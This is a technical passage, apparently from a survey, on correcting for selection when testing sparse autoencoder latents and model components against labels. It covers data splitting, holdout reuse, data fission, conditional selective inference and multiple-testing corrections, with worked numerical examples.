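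One proposal is to split the data many times and combine the results. In each split, the researcher selects variables on one half, tests them on the other and multiplies each p-value by the number of variables selected, up to a maximum of 1. Variables that aren't selected get a p-value of 1. The simplest combined p-value is twice the variable's median p-value across the splits.

The factor of two makes this valid even though the splits reuse the same texts. For an unrelated latent, the chance of an adjusted p-value below $\alpha/2$ in any one split is at most $\alpha/2$, so on average at most a share $\alpha/2$ of the splits produce one. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this share reaches one half is at most $(\alpha/2)/(1/2) = \alpha$. The same argument works for any other quantile $\gamma$ if the researcher divides by $\gamma$:

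$$Q_j(\gamma) = \min\left\{1,\ q_\gamma\big(\{P_j^{(b)}/\gamma : b = 1,\dots,B\}\big)\right\},$$

where $P_j^{(b)}$ is the adjusted p-value of variable $j$ in split $b$ and $q_\gamma$ takes the $\gamma$-quantile.

The median rule is strict, because a latent that reaches the top 20 in only 41% of the splits has a median p-value of 1 and cannot pass. Meinshausen and colleagues therefore recommend searching over all quantiles from 0.05 upwards and multiplying the smallest result by $1-\ln 0.05 \approx 4$ to correct for the search. Under that rule, a latent can pass at the 5% level if a fifth of the splits give it an adjusted p-value of 0.0025 or less.

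In simulations with 50 splits per dataset, the combined method usually found slightly more of the relevant variables than a single split and made far fewer false discoveries. On a real dataset of 287 DNA segments and 195 candidate binding motifs, it identified one motif at the 5% level, while a single split identified none.

Their guarantee concerns regression coefficients, which measure what each variable adds to the others, and it requires selection on the first half of the data to keep every relevant variable with high probability. If the selection drops a relevant latent and keeps a near-duplicate, the regression attributes the latent's effect to the duplicate. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) describes a weaker condition, which requires a gap between large and small coefficients and few small non-zero ones. A dictionary full of near-duplicates probably violates both conditions. The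 problem does not arise if the researcher tests each latent's association with the label separately.

In practice, the whole selection also has to be automated, because a person would otherwise have to read and discard latents by hand in each of 50 splits. Repeated splitting also uses every text for selection at some point, which leaves no untouched data for the next question.

### Using the test set more than once

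Researchers often return to a test set after seeing its results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who does so in a way that looks careful. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with a random label and 10,000 pure-noise attributes. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each, then built a classifier from the 500 with the largest training correlations. The classifier's held-out accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

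The winner's curse explains the gap. Noise attributes that pass the held-out check have an average correlation of about 0.015 in the held-out data, or 1.5 standard errors. Combining 500 of them gives a signal of about 7.6 against noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$, which yields an accuracy of $\Phi(7.6/22.4) \approx 63\%$. A researcher makes the same mistake by testing 20 latents on held-out reviews, dropping the 12 that fail, and reporting the accuracy on those same reviews of a probe built on the other eight.

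Dwork and colleagues' remedy is Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm computes it on both the training and held-out data. If the two values differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with added noise, and after doing this a fixed number of times it stops answering. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and the accuracy it reported was within about 0.04 of the true value.

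The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than an interpretability study usually has. For 100 questions, an error of at most 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the constants in the theorem require about 1.4 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theoretical settings for direct use and chose looser ones for their simulation, which still used 10,000 held-out examples.

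They also prove a simpler rule that can help with small datasets. If the researcher has learned only $k$ yes-or-no answers from the test set, then testing the next hypothesis at $0.05/2^k$ keeps its error rate at 5%. One answer halves the threshold, but learning which of 20 latents passed takes 20 answers and divides the threshold by about a million. With a few hundred texts, it is usually better to set aside two test sets at the start and use each once.

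*The Generic Holdout* (2018) has the narrower aim of letting a scientist explore one dataset freely and use the held-out one only to confirm findings before publication.

### Splitting each observation

A split also works badly for latents that rarely fire. If a latent fires on ten reviews, there is an 11% chance that at least eight of them land in the same half. Fisher's exact test compares how often the latent fires in each class. To reach a p-value of 0.0025, the latent would need at least ten firings in the second half, all in one class.

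Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, divide the information in every observation instead of dividing the observations. Suppose $X$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and known variance $\sigma^2$. The researcher draws artificial noise $Z$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance, then forms

$$f = X + \tau Z, \qquad g = X - Z/\tau.$$

The covariance of $f$ and $g$ is $\sigma^2-\sigma^2 = 0$, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the researcher can select on $f$ and test on $g$. Selection uses a share $1/(1+\tau^2)$ of the information, so $\tau = 1$ splits it evenly. Data thinning, which Neufeld and colleagues also review, splits the data into two independent parts that add up to the original. For a Poisson count, this means randomly assigning each counted event to one part or the other.

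Leiner and colleagues compared fission with splitting on simulated datasets of 16 points, each with one point that had an outsized influence on the regression. Fission found more of the relevant variables and gave narrower intervals. With larger samples and less skewed data, the two methods performed about equally well.

The method depends on knowing the distribution of the data, but SAE activations, with their many zeros and skewed positive values, fit neither a normal nor a Poisson distribution. Adding normal noise would at best make the two parts uncorrelated, not independent, so selecting features on one part could still bias the test on the other.

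A researcher could instead apply fission to the latents' z-scores, which are averages over many texts and so closer to normal. The added noise would then have to reproduce the correlations between latents, which means estimating 134 million pairwise correlations among 16,384 latents from 800 reviews. Errors in the variance also make the two parts correlated. If the researcher assumes half the true standard deviation and sets $\tau = 1$, the correlation is 0.6, so an unrelated latent that scores 4.1 standard errors in the first part will average about 2.5 in the second.

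Dividing the labels looks more promising. In their regression examples, Leiner and colleagues divide the outcome and leave the inputs unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, they flip each label with a known probability $p$. The researcher selects latents using the resulting noisy labels, then tests them on the true labels, conditional on the noisy ones. If sentiment is independent of the latents and the classes are balanced, a true label matches its noisy version with probability $1-p$ whatever the activations are, so the distribution of the activations doesn't matter. Flipping about 15% of the labels corresponds to an even split. The calculation is harder when some latents predict the label, because the test then depends on a model of that relationship.

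### Held-out tests of names and layers

HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva and colleagues, is an example of data splitting that uses a language model. They train the SAE on embeddings, each of which is a list of numbers summarising a whole text, so they don't need pooling. An L1-penalised regression selects exactly 20 latents per dataset. GPT-4o then compares ten texts that strongly activate a latent with ten that weakly activate it and proposes a name, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". It does this three times, and the researchers keep the name that best predicts the latent's activity.

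Movva and colleagues use held-out data to test each latent's name rather than the latent itself. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether each name applies to each held-out text, and a regression predicts the label from all 20 judgements. Of 60 names across the three datasets, 45 were significant at the 0.0025 threshold, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. When they skipped the SAE and selected directly from the embeddings, 30 names were significant.

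With thousands of held-out texts, even very small effects can be statistically significant. The 15 significant headline names had individual AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.58, although all 20 names together reached 0.69. In the congressional data, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant with an AUC of 0.50. This can happen because the regression tests what a name adds to the other 19, and a name can add information without being useful alone. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", probably because Republicans controlled that Congress and managed its business. The held-out speeches come from the same Congress, so testing on them could not reveal this confound.

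Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, applies a data split to parts of a language model instead of SAE latents. Mazaheri studied where Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, assembles information it needs for an answer, such as the language of a passage. Mazaheri screened 26 components on 20 passages and chose layer 39, then used 25 passages to choose one attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. Later experiments used larger sets, including a comparison on 80 passages, 55 of which had played no part in either choice.

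In the main experiment, Mazaheri replaced the activations at layer 39 with those from a passage in another language, then measured how much more often the model gave the answer implied by that language than it gave other wrong answers. In a second experiment, Mazaheri removed a single direction associated with the other language and measured how much this effect shrank.

| Effect at layer 39 | 25 selection passages | 55 held-out passages |
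|---|---|---|
| Replacing the activations | 0.400 (0.200 to 0.600) | 0.364 (0.236 to 0.491) |
| Removing one direction | 0.120 (0.000 to 0.280) | 0.218 (0.109 to 0.327) |

The first effect barely shrank, as expected with a strong effect and only 26 candidates. The second was clearly above zero only on the held-out passages. One secondary result was no longer significant on those passages.

Mazaheri also states what the split could not validate. The screen that picked the attention head used all 25 selection passages, so it could not be divided. The held-out passages also could not show that layer 39 was the right choice, because a different screen might have picked another layer. In a second task, tracking objects as they swapped places, the effect was spread over layers 39 and 48. Similarly, a latent can pass every held-out test for sentiment even if another sample of reviews would have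 led the researcher to a different latent.

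## Testing on the same data by conditioning on the selection

In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) develop a way to select and test on the same data instead of splitting it. The test compares the observed score only with scores from datasets that would have led to the same selection. A feature's selection then no longer counts as evidence, because the feature is selected in every dataset in the comparison.

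In Fithian and colleagues' simplest example, many scientists each estimate a quantity with a standard error of 1 and test it only if the estimate is more than 1 away from zero. If every true value is zero, the usual threshold of 1.96 gives an error rate of 5% across all the quantities but 16% across those tested. Raising the threshold to 2.41 brings the second rate, which they call the selective type I error, back to 5%. Data splitting is the simplest way to control this rate.

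### Two latents

Suppose a dictionary has only two latents, with independent z-scores, and the researcher reports whichever scores higher. The winner has a z-score of 4.3 and the runner-up 4.1. An ordinary one-sided p-value for the winner would be about 0.0000085. But given a runner-up at 4.1, the winner could only have won with a score above 4.1, so the right comparison is with the part of the normal distribution beyond that point:

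$$P(Z \ge 4.3 \mid Z > 4.1) = \frac{1-\Phi(4.3)}{1-\Phi(4.1)} \approx \frac{0.0000085}{0.0000207} \approx 0.41.$$

If the winner's score were the same but the runner-up had scored 3.0, the denominator would be 0.00135 and the p-value about 0.006, a change due only to the different margin.

The same formula applies to 16,384 independent latents, because the selected latent's value only has to exceed the largest value among the others. Dictionary size matters because it raises that second-highest value, typically to about 3.9 when every latent is noise.

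This test can miss overwhelming evidence. If two independent latents both track sentiment and score 7.1 and 7.0, the higher one's conditional p-value is 0.49, although noise would almost never produce either score. The researcher can avoid this by selecting a list of latents and testing each one. The limit each score must exceed is then the highest score left off the list. If the list has 20 latents and the 21st-highest score is 3.23, the latent that scored 7.0 has a p-value of about two in a billion.

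### The general result

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, extend this calculation to any selection rule that amounts to a set of linear inequalities. Let $y$ be the list of outcomes, one per text, and let $x_i$ hold the pooled activations of latent $i$ on those texts. Lee and colleagues treat the activations as fixed and the outcomes as normal, $y \sim N(\mu, \Sigma)$, with a known covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The selection event is

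$$Ay \le b,$$

where each row is one comparison that the selection rule made. If the researcher scores latents by $x_i^\top y$, for example, "latent 1 beat latent 2" is the single inequality $(x_2-x_1)^\top y \le 0$.

The quantity to test is $\theta = \eta^\top\mu$, where $\eta$ is a vector chosen to pick out the effect of interest, such as $\eta = x_1$ for the association between latent 1 and the outcome. Its estimate is $\eta^\top y$. The outcomes can then be written as

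$$y = c\,(\eta^\top y) + r, \qquad c = \frac{\Sigma\eta}{\eta^\top\Sigma\eta}.$$

The remainder $r$ is uncorrelated with $\eta^\top y$, and under normality that makes the two independent. Substituting this into row $j$ of the selection event gives

$$(Ac)_j\,(\eta^\top y) \le b_j - (Ar)_j.$$

Dividing by $(Ac)_j$ turns each row into an upper limit on $\eta^\top y$ if $(Ac)_j$ is positive and a lower limit if it is negative. Rows where it is zero involve only $r$. The tightest limits are

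$$V^- = \max_{j:(Ac)_j<0}\frac{b_j-(Ar)_j}{(Ac)_j}, \qquad V^+ = \min_{j:(Ac)_j>0}\frac{b_j-(Ar)_j}{(Ac)_j}.$$

With $r$ held at its observed value, these limits are constants. The selection therefore only restricts $\eta^\top y$ to the interval from $V^-$ to $V^+$, and its distribution is a normal curve cut off at those points. Writing $s^2 = \eta^\top\Sigma\eta$, the quantity

$$F_\theta = \frac{\Phi\big((\eta^\top y-\theta)/s\big)-\Phi\big((V^--\theta)/s\big)}{\Phi\big((V^+-\theta)/s\big)-\Phi\big((V^--\theta)/s\big)}$$

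is uniform between 0 and 1 when $\theta$ is the true value. The one-sided p-value is $1-F_0$, and the values of $\theta$ for which $F_\theta$ lies between 0.025 and 0.975 form a 95% confidence interval. Setting $V^- = 4.1$, $V^+ = \infty$ and $s = 1$ gives the two-latent ratio again.

If the two z-scores have correlation $\rho$, the lower limit is $(z_2-\rho z_1)/(1-\rho)$. For a winner at 4.3 and a runner-up at 4.1, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the limit from 4.1 to 2.3 and the p-value from 0.41 to 0.0008. The limit falls because the scores of near-duplicates rise and fall together, so the winner could have scored much lower and still have won.

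### Top-k lists

Lee and Taylor (2014), in *Exact Post Model Selection Inference for Marginal Screening*, apply the result to the rule that keeps the $k$ variables with the largest $|x_i^\top y|$. Every selected variable $i$ has to beat every unselected variable $j$ in absolute value, so

$$s_i x_i^\top y \ge \pm\, x_j^\top y,$$

where $s_i$ is the sign of variable $i$'s score. For 20 latents out of 16,384, this and the sign conditions make 654,580 inequalities. With fixed class sizes, the usual scores for latents fit this form. The mean difference is linear in the labels, AUC is too if $x_i$ holds ranks instead of activations, and Cohen's $d$ orders latents exactly as their correlation with the label does.

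Lee and Taylor simulated 20 observations of 200 variables, two of them relevant, and computed 90% intervals for the two variables that scored highest. Ordinary intervals could contain the true value far less than 90% of the time unless the signal was very strong. Intervals conditioned on the selection contained it 90% of the time at every signal strength.

The intervals are for coefficients in a regression on the selected variables, and a variable's coefficient can change when the set of selected variables changes. A researcher who only wants to claim that a latent is associated with the label should set $\eta = x_i$.

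For that simpler claim, conditioning often gains nothing over a Bonferroni correction. Suppose nearly all of $M$ independent latents are noise, and the $k$ highest absolute z-scores exceed a cutoff $c$. Then $1-\Phi(c) \approx k/2M$. A latent with score $z$ has the conditional p-value $(1-\Phi(z))/(1-\Phi(c))$, which has to be below $0.05/k$ after correcting for $k$ tests. Multiplying out gives

$$1-\Phi(z) \le \frac{0.05}{k}\times\frac{k}{2M} = \frac{0.05}{2M},$$

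which is the Bonferroni threshold for all $M$ latents, so the two tests have about the same power. If many latents are related to sentiment, the cutoff rises and the conditional test becomes the weaker of the two. Its advantages are that it also gives confidence intervals and that it can test regression coefficients, for which Bonferroni would have to count every list that the rule could have produced.

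### L1-penalised logistic regression

An L1 penalty in ordinary linear regression also produces linear inequalities if the researcher conditions on the signs of the selected coefficients as well as on the list. Lee and colleagues show that conditioning on the list alone gives narrower intervals when signals are weak, but requires computing the limits for all $2^k$ combinations of signs.

Logistic regression, which Dugan and colleagues used to build their text detector, is harder because the fitted probabilities are not linear in the labels. Taylor and Tibshirani (2016), in *Post-selection inference for L1-penalized likelihood models*, work with the coefficients instead of the labels. They start from the penalised coefficients $\hat\beta$ of the selected variables and take one step towards the unpenalised fit:

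$$\bar\beta = \hat\beta + \lambda\, I(\hat\beta)^{-1}s.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty, $s$ is the vector of signs, and $I$ is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. Without selection, $\bar\beta$ would be roughly normal in large samples, with covariance $I^{-1}$. Requiring each penalised coefficient to have its observed sign imposes a linear inequality on $\bar\beta$, so the truncated normal formula applies approximately.

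Taylor and Tibshirani added 100 columns of random numbers to the nine predictors in a heart disease dataset. Some of the random columns looked significant with ordinary p-values, but none did with the adjusted p-values. Taylor and Tibshirani sketch the theory but don't prove it. It assumes that the selected list includes every relevant variable, that $\lambda$ was fixed beforehand, and that the number of candidates stays fixed as the sample grows. In the heart disease example, they chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which the theory doesn't cover. A study with 16,384 latents and 800 reviews is also far from having a small, fixed number of candidates.

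*Selective Inference via Marginal Screening for High Dimensional Classification* (Umezu and Takeuchi, 2019) allows far more candidates than texts. Umezu and Takeuchi keep the top $k$ variables, fit an unpenalised logistic regression to them, and show that only the largest of the unselected scores affects the limits. Their result is also a large-sample approximation, and it requires $k^3$ to be small compared with the number of texts. For 20 latents, $k^3$ is already 8,000. The result also requires selected and unselected variables to be only weakly correlated, which fails when the list includes one latent and leaves out its near-duplicate.

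### Labels are not normal

The exact result assumes normal outcomes with a known variance. Lee and colleagues note that the variance is hard to estimate when there are more variables than observations, though under a further condition an overestimate only makes the intervals too wide. Yes-or-no labels avoid part of this problem, because under the null hypothesis their variance follows from the share of positive texts.

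The normality assumption is harder to defend. A z-score's distribution may be close to normal near its centre, but the conditional p-value is a ratio of two extreme tail probabilities. Fithian and colleagues warn that the normal approximation may be poor for a truncated distribution even when it is good for the full distribution, and that it may never become good if the cutoff rises with the sample size.

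Suppose only 5% of the texts are positive and an unrelated latent fires equally strongly on ten texts, four of them positive. Its z-score is about 5.1. If the best unselected score is 3.23, the truncated normal formula gives a p-value of 0.0003. The correct conditional p-value comes from counting the possible labels of the ten texts. The latent passes 3.23 if at least three are positive, which has probability 0.0115, and the probability of at least four is 0.0010. Dividing the second by the first gives a p-value of about 0.09. With balanced classes, the error is much smaller and tends to make the test conservative.

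An exact calculation is not available for logistic regression in general. Testing one coefficient requires holding fixed, for every other latent in the model, the sum of the labels weighted by that latent's activations. When activations are continuous, usually only the observed labels give exactly those sums, so there are no other datasets to compare with.

Knowing the covariance also requires knowing how the texts depend on one another. When texts share a template, the simplest fix is again to average within templates, this time before selection.

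### Very wide intervals

When the winner barely beats the runner-up, conditioning on the selection leaves little information for the test. In the two-latent example, the ordinary 95% interval for the winner's expected z-score is [2.3, 6.3]. Conditioning on the selection widens it to [1.1, 6.3] if the runner-up's z-score is 3.0, and to [−14.2, 5.8] if it is 4.1.

Lee and colleagues explain that when a truncated normal variable lands near its limit, a huge range of means fits the observation. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose the score exceeds its lower limit $V^-$ by a small margin $\varepsilon$. If the true mean $\theta$ is far below the limit, the margin has nearly an exponential distribution with rate $V^--\theta$. The lower end of the interval therefore solves

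$$e^{-(V^--\theta)\varepsilon} = 0.025, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta \approx V^- - \frac{3.7}{\varepsilon}.$$

Halving the margin $\varepsilon$ roughly doubles the length of the interval. Margins close to zero are common enough that the average of $1/\varepsilon$ diverges, so the expected length is infinite.

The problem mostly disappears for strong effects. Lee and colleagues analysed a diabetes dataset in which the L1 penalty selected four variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals nearly matched the ordinary ones, while the intervals from data splitting were about 1.4 times as wide. One weaker variable lost significance after the adjustment. For SAE latents, the method will probably work well for a latent that scores far above the cutoff and give almost no information about the lowest-ranked few on the list.

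### Adding noise or holding back some data

Wide intervals arise because the selection applies a sharp cutoff to the same scores used in the test. One remedy is to blur the cutoff by adding random noise to the data before selecting. Taylor and Tibshirani describe an earlier method by Tian and Taylor that does this and then tests on the original data, conditional on the noisy selection.

Suppose the researcher adds an independent standard normal draw to each of the two z-scores and picks the latent with the higher noisy score. If the loser's noisy score is 4.1 and the winner's original score is 4.3, the conditional p-value is about 0.003, compared with 0.41 without the noise. The p-value is smaller because a latent with a much lower original score could have won with a large noise draw, so an original score as high as 4.3 is unlikely under the null hypothesis, even for a winner.

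Adding noise to the scores makes the selection worse. Among 16,384 unrelated latents, the best noisy score would typically be about 5.8, and a latent with an original score of 4.3 would beat it only about 7% of the time. Using less noise harms the selection less but brings back some of the wide intervals. Noise also makes the calculation harder, and Tian and Taylor's version requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, a form of repeated random simulation. Data fission adds noise in a similar way but tests only on a part of the data that is independent of the noisy scores, so it throws away information that the conditional test keeps.

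Fithian and colleagues propose data carving as another remedy. The researcher selects on part of the data, as in splitting, but tests on all of it, conditional on the selection. In their example, two independent measurements have the same unknown mean and a standard error of 1, and the researcher continues only if the first exceeds 3. Splitting then uses only the second measurement, while carving uses the sum of both, conditional on the first exceeding 3. If the true mean is far above 3, the condition excludes almost nothing, and the splitting interval is about 41% longer than the carving interval. If the mean is far below 3, a first measurement that exceeds 3 is almost certain to be just above it and so adds almost no information about the mean, and carving does about as well as splitting.

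They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, some other test has the same error rate as the data-splitting test and at least as much power against every alternative. The gain for SAE latents can be modest. Suppose the researcher picks the top 20 latents on half of the 800 reviews and tests them in the direction found there. For a true $d$ of 0.3, carving would raise the power from 23% to about 27%, still below the 34% from using Bonferroni on all the data.

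Carving also gives up the main practical advantage of splitting, because the researcher needs a mathematical description of what happened in the first half.

### Describing every choice

The condition has to cover everything that led to the test. If a researcher chooses between layers, pooling rules or penalties after looking at the labels, the test must compare the observed result with results from datasets that would have led to all the same choices.

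*Statistical Test for Feature Selection Pipelines by Selective Inference* (Shiraishi, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2024) does this for pipelines built from three ways of filling in missing values, three outlier detectors and three selection rules. The test can also account for choosing between pipelines by cross-validation, as long as the researcher specified those pipelines in advance. *Statistical Test for Auto Feature Engineering by Selective Inference* (Matsukawa, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2024) covers an algorithm that builds new variables by applying functions such as sines and products to existing ones, then keeps those that improve the fit. Both groups had to derive the selection event by hand for their type of algorithm.

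*Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, August 2026) automates this step. The user writes the selection rule as ordinary array code. The paper's software, AutoSI, varies the tested quantity while holding $r$ fixed, which traces a line of possible datasets, and reruns the code along that line. It stores every intermediate number as a ratio of two polynomials in the tested quantity, so each comparison in the code, such as finding the largest score, can change its outcome only where one of these polynomials crosses zero. The software finds the nearest crossings, moves just past them and runs the code again. The intervals that give the observed selection together form the range for the truncated normal distribution.

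The comparisons in top-$k$ screening are linear. For an L1-penalised regression whose penalty was chosen by three-fold cross-validated $R^2$ (the share of variance explained), the comparisons involve polynomials of degree up to twelve, which earlier exact methods could not handle.

In simulations with 20 variables and 100 to 400 observations, AutoSI kept the error rate at 5% and had more power than Bonferroni. However, Katsuoka and colleagues multiplied each Bonferroni p-value by $2^{20}$, about a million, to cover every possible subset of the variables. One of their selection rules always keeps three variables, so it could have returned only 1,140 different sets. The comparison therefore understates how powerful a Bonferroni correction could be.

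AutoSI still assumes normal outcomes with known covariance. It handles code made up of arithmetic and comparisons, which seems to exclude logistic regression, since fitting it requires exponentials. The running time grows with the degree of the polynomials, and a search over 16,384 latents at several layers would be far larger than any of the simulations. Software can't encode a researcher's reading of the top latents, because nobody can rerun that judgement on every dataset along the line.

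### Learned representations

Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, bring conditional inference closer to the SAE setting. They pass gene measurements through a trained neural network, group the samples by their positions in the network's internal space, and test whether individual genes differ between the groups. The network is linear within each region of its input space, so the software can track its output along the line of possible datasets and record where the groups would change.

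In one experiment, they clustered 1,500 immune cells of a single type and tested 1,000 genes for each pair of clusters. They did the same with cells of three types.

| Cells | Clusters compared | Significant genes, ordinary test | Significant genes, conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 0 and 1 | 507 | 34 |
| One type | 0 and 2 | 426 | 99 |
| One type | 1 and 2 | 717 | 78 |
| Three types | 0 and 1 | 668 | 639 |
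| Three types | 0 and 2 | 452 | 279 |
| Three types | 1 and 2 | 732 | 699 |

Mizui and colleagues did not correct for the number of genes, so about 50 in 1,000 would pass at the 5% level by chance. Most of the counts for a single cell type are not far from that, and most of the differences between real cell types remain significant. Nobody knows which genes truly differ, so the table cannot show the error rate.

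Their theory requires the network to be trained on data independent of the test data. Otherwise the training becomes part of the selection, and the test would have to condition on it too. The requirement is less strict for latents selected with labels, because Lee and colleagues' test treats the activations as fixed and only the outcomes as random. The dictionary may even have been trained on the labelled texts, as long as neither its training nor the choice of dictionary used the labels.

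Clustering texts by their SAE latents, without labels, would bring back the stricter requirement. It would also raise a new difficulty, because the text passes through a language model before reaching the SAE, and language models contain operations that are not piecewise linear. A researcher could instead treat the model's activations as the raw data, but would have to assume they are normally distributed with a known covariance.

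For labelled texts, the largest gap is the lack of a conditional test that works with yes-or-no labels, rarely active latents and more latents than texts, without relying on a normal approximation in the extreme tails. Until one exists, a researcher with balanced classes and a simple top-$k$ rule could use the truncated normal formula for latents that fire often and score well above the cutoff. Held-out texts are safer for rare latents or for lists that a person has edited.

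## Correcting for every candidate feature

A conditional test requires an exact description of how the researcher chose the latents. Without one, the researcher can test every latent that could have been chosen, using a significance threshold strict enough to account for testing them all. This requires a complete list of candidates, but the researcher can then choose freely among the latents that pass.

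Suppose the researcher tests all 16,384 latents, and the probability that even one unrelated latent passes is at most 5%. Choosing among the latents that pass doesn't change that probability. If no unrelated latent has passed, the researcher can keep the ten highest scores or the one latent that best suits the paper without including an unrelated one. The same reasoning applies to confidence intervals. If all 16,384 intervals simultaneously contain their true values with 95% probability, then whichever interval the researcher reports contains its true value with at least that probability.

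For regression coefficients, *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves that intervals are protected against every possible selection rule only if they are all right at once. The proof constructs the worst possible rule, which in effect picks an interval that misses its true value whenever there is one.

### Thresholds for a whole dictionary

The Bonferroni correction tests each of $M$ latents at $0.05/M$. The chance that some unrelated latent passes is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is at most 5% no matter how the latents are correlated. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/M$, the next with $0.05/(M-1)$, and so on until one fails. It has the same guarantee and slightly more power, but the difference is negligible in a large dictionary.

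A researcher who can tolerate a few errors can limit the k-FWER, the probability of $k$ or more false discoveries. The simplest way is to test each latent at $0.05k/M$. The expected number of false discoveries is then at most $0.05k$, so by Markov's inequality the probability of $k$ or more is at most 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $R$ for which

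$$p_{(R)} \le \frac{Rq}{M},$$

and reports the first $R$ latents. At a threshold of $Rq/M$, about $Rq$ unrelated latents pass at most, which is a share $q$ of the $R$ reported. The guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some forms of positive dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version holds under any dependence, but it divides $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/M$, which is about 10.3 for 16,384 latents.

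To compare the procedures, suppose the researcher has 400 reviews per class, 200 latents have a true $d$ of 0.3, and the other 16,184 are unrelated to sentiment.

| Procedure | Guarantee at 5% | Threshold in standard errors | Related latents found | Unrelated latents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Probability of any false discovery | 4.67 | 67 | 0.05 |
| k-FWER, $k=5$ | Probability of five or more | 4.32 | 93 | 0.25 |
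| Benjamini-Yekutieli | FDR, any dependence | 4.16 | 107 | 0.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | FDR, limited dependence | 3.48 | 155 | 8 |

Benjamini-Hochberg finds more than twice as many related latents as Bonferroni, but its guarantee no longer holds if the researcher selects further from the list. If the researcher discusses only the five most surprising of the 163 latents on the list, all five could be among the eight false ones.

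Near-duplicates cause a related problem. Suppose the 155 related latents are all near-copies of one detector of the word "excellent". The correction still allows eight false discoveries alongside them, so a researcher who merges the copies can end up with one real finding and eight false ones.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005) extended FDR control to confidence intervals. Their false coverage rate is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. To keep this rate at $q$, a researcher who reports $R$ of $M$ latents gives each an interval with confidence level $1-Rq/M$. For the 163 latents above, that level is 99.95%, and each interval extends 0.25 either side of the estimated $d$, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary 95% interval and 0.33 for Bonferroni. If the researcher reports only five latents, the margin grows to 0.31. The simple version of the guarantee assumes limited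 dependence between the estimates. The intervals are wider to allow for the winner's curse, but they are still centred on the inflated estimates.

### What a corrected list can contain

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, applied Holm's correction to a full dictionary of 24,576 latents. They gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another. The model had to complete each sentence with the recipient's name, and it failed on 61. They compared each latent's activation on failures and successes. They chose Holm over Benjamini-Hochberg because they planned to interpret each significant latent individually.

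Of the 24,576 latents, 146 passed. The strongest had a $d$ of 2.93 and an automatic description about cryptographic keys. It was almost inactive except when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences but on only 19 of the other 255. The correction worked, since chance cannot explain this association. But the latent detects a word, and removing it from the model did not improve accuracy on the "keys" sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

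The 300 sentences used only eight objects. The tests treat the sentences as independent, which is reasonable for predicting results on new sentences with the same objects. It is less reasonable for a claim about failure in general, because the evidence for this latent comes largely from one of the eight objects.

Larger datasets make such lists longer. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) prove in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* that, in randomised trials with SAE latents as outcomes, every latent that the treatment affects even slightly will eventually pass a Bonferroni test as the trial grows. The same holds when latents are compared across text labels. With a million reviews per class, a true $d$ of 0.007 is usually enough to pass, so a latent that mainly detects food could pass because it fires slightly more on praise.

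Their remedy, Neural Effect Search, keeps only the significant latent with the largest effect. It then retests the others while adjusting for that latent, and repeats until none is significant. In simulated trials built from photographs of faces, with two true effects, the standard methods returned more and more irrelevant latents as the sample grew. Even when the researchers limited each method to the correct number of latents, the standard methods found the stronger effect but missed the other, while Neural Effect Search usually found both.

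They also applied it to 44 videos of ants from a real trial. It returned two latents, one for grooming and one for a coloured mark in the background that happened to correlate with the treatment. They dropped the Bonferroni correction because there were so few videos, so the test offers little protection against chance findings. Earlier analyses based on manual annotation had found the same grooming effect, which is better evidence for that latent than the test result.

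### Coefficients in a model chosen from the data

For regression coefficients, the correction has to account for every model the selection could have produced, not just every latent. Ten candidate variables give 1,023 possible models, which contain 5,120 coefficients in total.

Berk and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, construct intervals that cover all of these coefficients at once. They replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger constant $K$, chosen so that, with 95% probability, every estimate in every model is within $K$ standard errors of the coefficient it estimates. The intervals remain valid after any selection, even if nobody planned it or wrote it down.

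*Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) describes the method's practical limits. $K$ depends on the correlations between the variables, so the researcher has to find it by simulation. The method also needs an independent estimate of the outcome's variance. At the time of that comparison, the method existed only for continuous outcomes, not for labels such as positive and negative.

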